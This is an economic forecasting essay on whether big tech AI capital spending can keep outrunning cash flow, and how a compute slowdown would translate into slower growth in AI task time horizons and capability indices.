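Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it invests any. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. Epoch AI fitted trends to both operating cash flow and cash capex for the five hyperscalers, using quarters from the second of 2023 to the first of 2026. Capex grew about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. The time until they meet is

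years = ln(cash flow ÷ capex) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.23)

A company that spends 80 percent of its cash flow on capex would therefore reach 100 percent in about eight months. On current trends, the five companies' combined capex would overtake their combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend at a different date moves that crossing to between the second and fourth quarters.

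Readers can check this against the third-quarter results. Alphabet's figures come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*; Amazon's come from 董, *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*; and Meta's free cash flow comes from EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

| Company | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capex ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trend |
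|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | About mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | First quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | about 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | Third quarter of 2027 |

Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, but it would have needed to be about $45 billion that quarter to offset Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' free cash flow over the past twelve months at $62.4 billion. Subtracting Alphabet's $19.7 billion and Amazon's −$42.4 billion leaves about $85 billion for Microsoft and Meta over the whole year, so Microsoft is very unlikely to have produced $45 billion in one quarter. Oracle's free cash flow was already negative, so the five companies' combined free cash flow was almost certainly negative by the third quarter, as the trend suggested.

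Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than their own trends implied, though partly for temporary reasons. Alphabet's would have been about $8.4 billion if $17.4 billion had not gone into things like inventory, unpaid customer bills and taxes. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta had to pay for legal settlements as well as AI. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, so the companies' combined free cash flow could briefly turn positive again.

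### How long companies can borrow

A company with negative free cash flow can keep building by borrowing or selling shares. It can also report a profit, because depreciation spreads the expense of capital investments over several years. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9 percent, in the same quarter. It also took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt, while Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares.

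Suppose the five companies' capex and cash flow were both $200 billion in the quarter when they crossed, and that both trends continue:

| Time after crossing | Quarterly capex ($bn) | Quarterly cash flow ($bn) | Shortfall, annualized ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 340 | 246 | 376 |
| Two years | 578 | 303 | about 1,100 |

The first shortfall, $94 billion a quarter, looks manageable, since Amazon and Alphabet alone raised $89 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The second is nearly three times as large and would come on top of existing debt. Amazon's long-term debt has already grown from $65.6 billion to $173.1 billion in nine months. Its quarterly interest bill has more than tripled to $1.7 billion, though that is still only 6 percent of its operating income.

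Investors may object to capital spending before lenders do. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent after its results, erasing about $500 billion of market value (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Slower growth in search advertising also contributed, so the fall can't be attributed to capital spending alone.

Companies can also lease data centers instead of buying them. Hyperscalers have disclosed over $1.1 trillion of leases that haven't started, according to Morgan Stanley. If they switch to leasing, cash capex could slow while data center construction continues, so analysts should track new leases alongside capex. Smaller cloud companies with weaker credit ratings have less room to borrow or lease, so they will probably have to slow down first.

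### How far leading AI companies can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than total capex as long as they can take over chips that others use now. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, then

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

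They would reach 40 percent in about two and a half years and 80 percent in just under five. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the supply of chips. The actual limit is probably lower, because Google and Meta need many of their chips for advertising and other products, and rival developers want chips too.

The limit would come sooner if the industry slowed down while the leaders didn't. If the world's compute only doubled each year, the leaders' share would also double each year and reach 80 percent after two years. A slowdown in capex could stay hidden at first, because the leading companies would keep growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

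Once AI companies run out of chips to take over, their capital spending would have to more than double every year to quadruple their compute annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. OpenAI's plans already allow for slower growth. It expects to have data center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, compared with threefold a year before.

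### Power and chip supply

Equipment shortages can delay data centers even when money is available. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, has sold out until 2029, and turbine prices have tripled since the early 2020s to about $3,000 per kilowatt. For a one-gigawatt data center, the higher price adds about $2 billion to an up-front cost of around $38 billion, but the wait of several years is the bigger problem. Memory chips are also scarce.

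Data centers now take up to three years to build, and the cost of AI chips has risen by about 20 percent, according to Morgan Stanley research summarized in 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍*. Part of the planned increase in capital spending will therefore pay for higher prices instead of more computers. Morgan Stanley still expects the capacity of five large companies to grow from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to 120 in 2028, or 1.6-fold a year.

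Shortages can lower spending as well as raise it. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, although demand still exceeded what it could serve. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data center projects canceled in the first quarter of 2026 after local pushback.

### From slower compute to slower capability

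Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a way to turn slower growth in compute into slower growth in capability. Their model has three steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute (training compute × algorithmic efficiency).
2. Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute, and each further improvement is harder to find. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute.
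3. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = c × growth of research compute

where both growth rates are logarithmic and c is a constant estimated from past data. If research compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that each use the same methods across several sizes. Within each family, 1 percent more training compute was associated with a time horizon about 0.45 percent longer. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after adjusting for the amount of training data. The largest models gained somewhat less than a straight line would imply.

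The team then used OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, the time horizon would reach one month of work in 2033 instead of 2029. The time horizon for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time would reach one month seven years later than it would without the slowdown. More distant milestones would be delayed longer because more of the progress toward them would come after the slowdown begins.

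These dates are outdated because they assume that time horizons double every seven months, while METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. The constant c is also doubtful, because it comes from comparing two steadily rising series and seems to have risen since 2024. The model is still useful for estimating the effect of a slowdown if recent progress depends on compute.

It also leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues let staff numbers keep growing at their usual rate, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by 45 percent instead of 50.

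### Two scenarios

In the first scenario, capex, compute per dollar and the leading developers' share of compute keep growing at their recent rates. In the second, capex grows 60 percent in 2027 and then 14 percent a year, the rate Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2028, and the leading developers' share stops rising in 2028. Both scenarios assume that time horizons grow tenfold a year when research compute grows at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, so c = ln 10 ÷ ln 3.3, or about 1.9.

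| Growth factor per year | Continued growth | Slowdown, 2027 | Slowdown, 2028 and 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.14 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Frontier share of compute | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Research compute | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Time horizon | 10 | 8.9 | 2.8 |

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026:

| End of year | Continued growth (hours) | Slowdown (hours) |
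|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 240 | 210 |
| 2028 | 2,400 | 600 |
| 2029 | 24,000 | 1,700 |

Both scenarios reach a time horizon of one month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in November 2027, about two weeks apart. The faster scenario reaches one year (about 2,000 hours) in December 2028, and the slower one does so 15 months later, in March 2030. Even in the slower scenario, time horizons still grow almost threefold a year.

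By the end of 2029, the time horizon is 14 times as long with continued growth as with the slowdown, but the ratio depends heavily on c. If time horizons grow at their average pace since 2023 (6.9-fold a year), the ratio is 9. If they grow only as fast as research compute, which is close to what Whitfill and colleagues found in older data, the ratio is 4.

Continued growth would be hard to finance because it requires about $3.6 trillion of capex in 2029. It would also give OpenAI and Anthropic more than half of the world's AI compute. Progress in capability could slow a year or more later than the table shows, because model releases lag behind spending and existing chips keep running after purchases slow.

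A similar calculation works for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Continued growth adds about 15 points a year. In the slowdown, the gain is about 7 points a year if algorithmic progress slows along with compute, and about 11 if efficiency keeps tripling every year. The effect of a spending slowdown depends heavily on whether better methods require more compute.

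### Diminishing returns and AI-assisted research

The International AI Safety Report 2026 considers it plausible that progress slows or levels off by 2030, for example because data or energy runs short, but also that it speeds up. Whitfill and colleagues' results imply that, with methods held constant, doubling a model's time horizon takes about 4.6 times as much training compute (2^(1 ÷ 0.454)). If the weaker gains of their largest models are the start of a trend, this multiple will keep rising. In a version of their forecast that allows for this, the slowdown delays a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

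AI models that help to improve their successors could offset these diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback must be for progress to speed up without any growth in staff or compute:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, so each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after its models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), less than the required 15 percent, and the true figure is probably lower because the staff probably overestimated the gain.

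With feedback of this strength, AI assistance speeds up progress, but progress still slows when compute and staff grow more slowly. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest gains could be larger. If productivity had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points alone, the gain would be 19 percent per point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the feedback has been getting stronger. In a comparison by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models.

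The strongest counterargument is that researchers need compute to test ideas, no matter who thinks of them. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but a company could run only twice as many experiments, most of the ideas couldn't be tested right away. Whitfill and colleagues assume this limit in their model, so their forecast can't be evidence against a rapid feedback loop. AI may also speed up only research whose results computers can check easily, such as making code run faster. Models could then keep improving on software tasks while progress elsewhere slowed.

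### Signs to watch

The two scenarios are almost the same in 2027, so capex guidance for that year won't distinguish between them. Guidance for 2028, which companies will probably give early that year, should be much more informative, because the four largest companies would spend about $2.1 trillion if growth continues and about $1.3 trillion if it slows. If they plan less than $1 trillion for 2027, growth will have slowed earlier than in either scenario.

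Some signs could appear sooner. The four companies' 2026 guidance leaves roughly $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as they spent in the third. To keep to its guidance of $220 billion for the year, Amazon would have to spend 37 percent less in the fourth quarter than in the third. A higher total would suggest that its guidance, like analysts' past forecasts, was too low. Goldman Sachs also tracks memory prices, chip rental prices, and imports of chipmaking equipment into Taiwan and South Korea. In August 2026, all of its indicators were near the top of their range since 2022.

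Chip rental prices are especially useful because they can show why spending has slowed. If growth in capital spending falls while rental prices rise, companies probably can't get enough power or equipment, and growth could recover once suppliers catch up. If both fall, customers probably don't want all the compute on offer, and companies will find it harder to borrow to buy more.

The best test of the link between money and capability would come a year or two after a slowdown in spending. If time horizons then took about eight months to double and the ECI rose by about 7 points a year, that would support Whitfill and colleagues' model. An ECI rise of about 11 points a year would suggest that methods can keep improving at their old pace without faster growth in compute. If progress didn't slow at all, even after the leading developers had stopped gaining a larger share of the world's chips,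 feedback from AI-assisted research would be a likely explanation.
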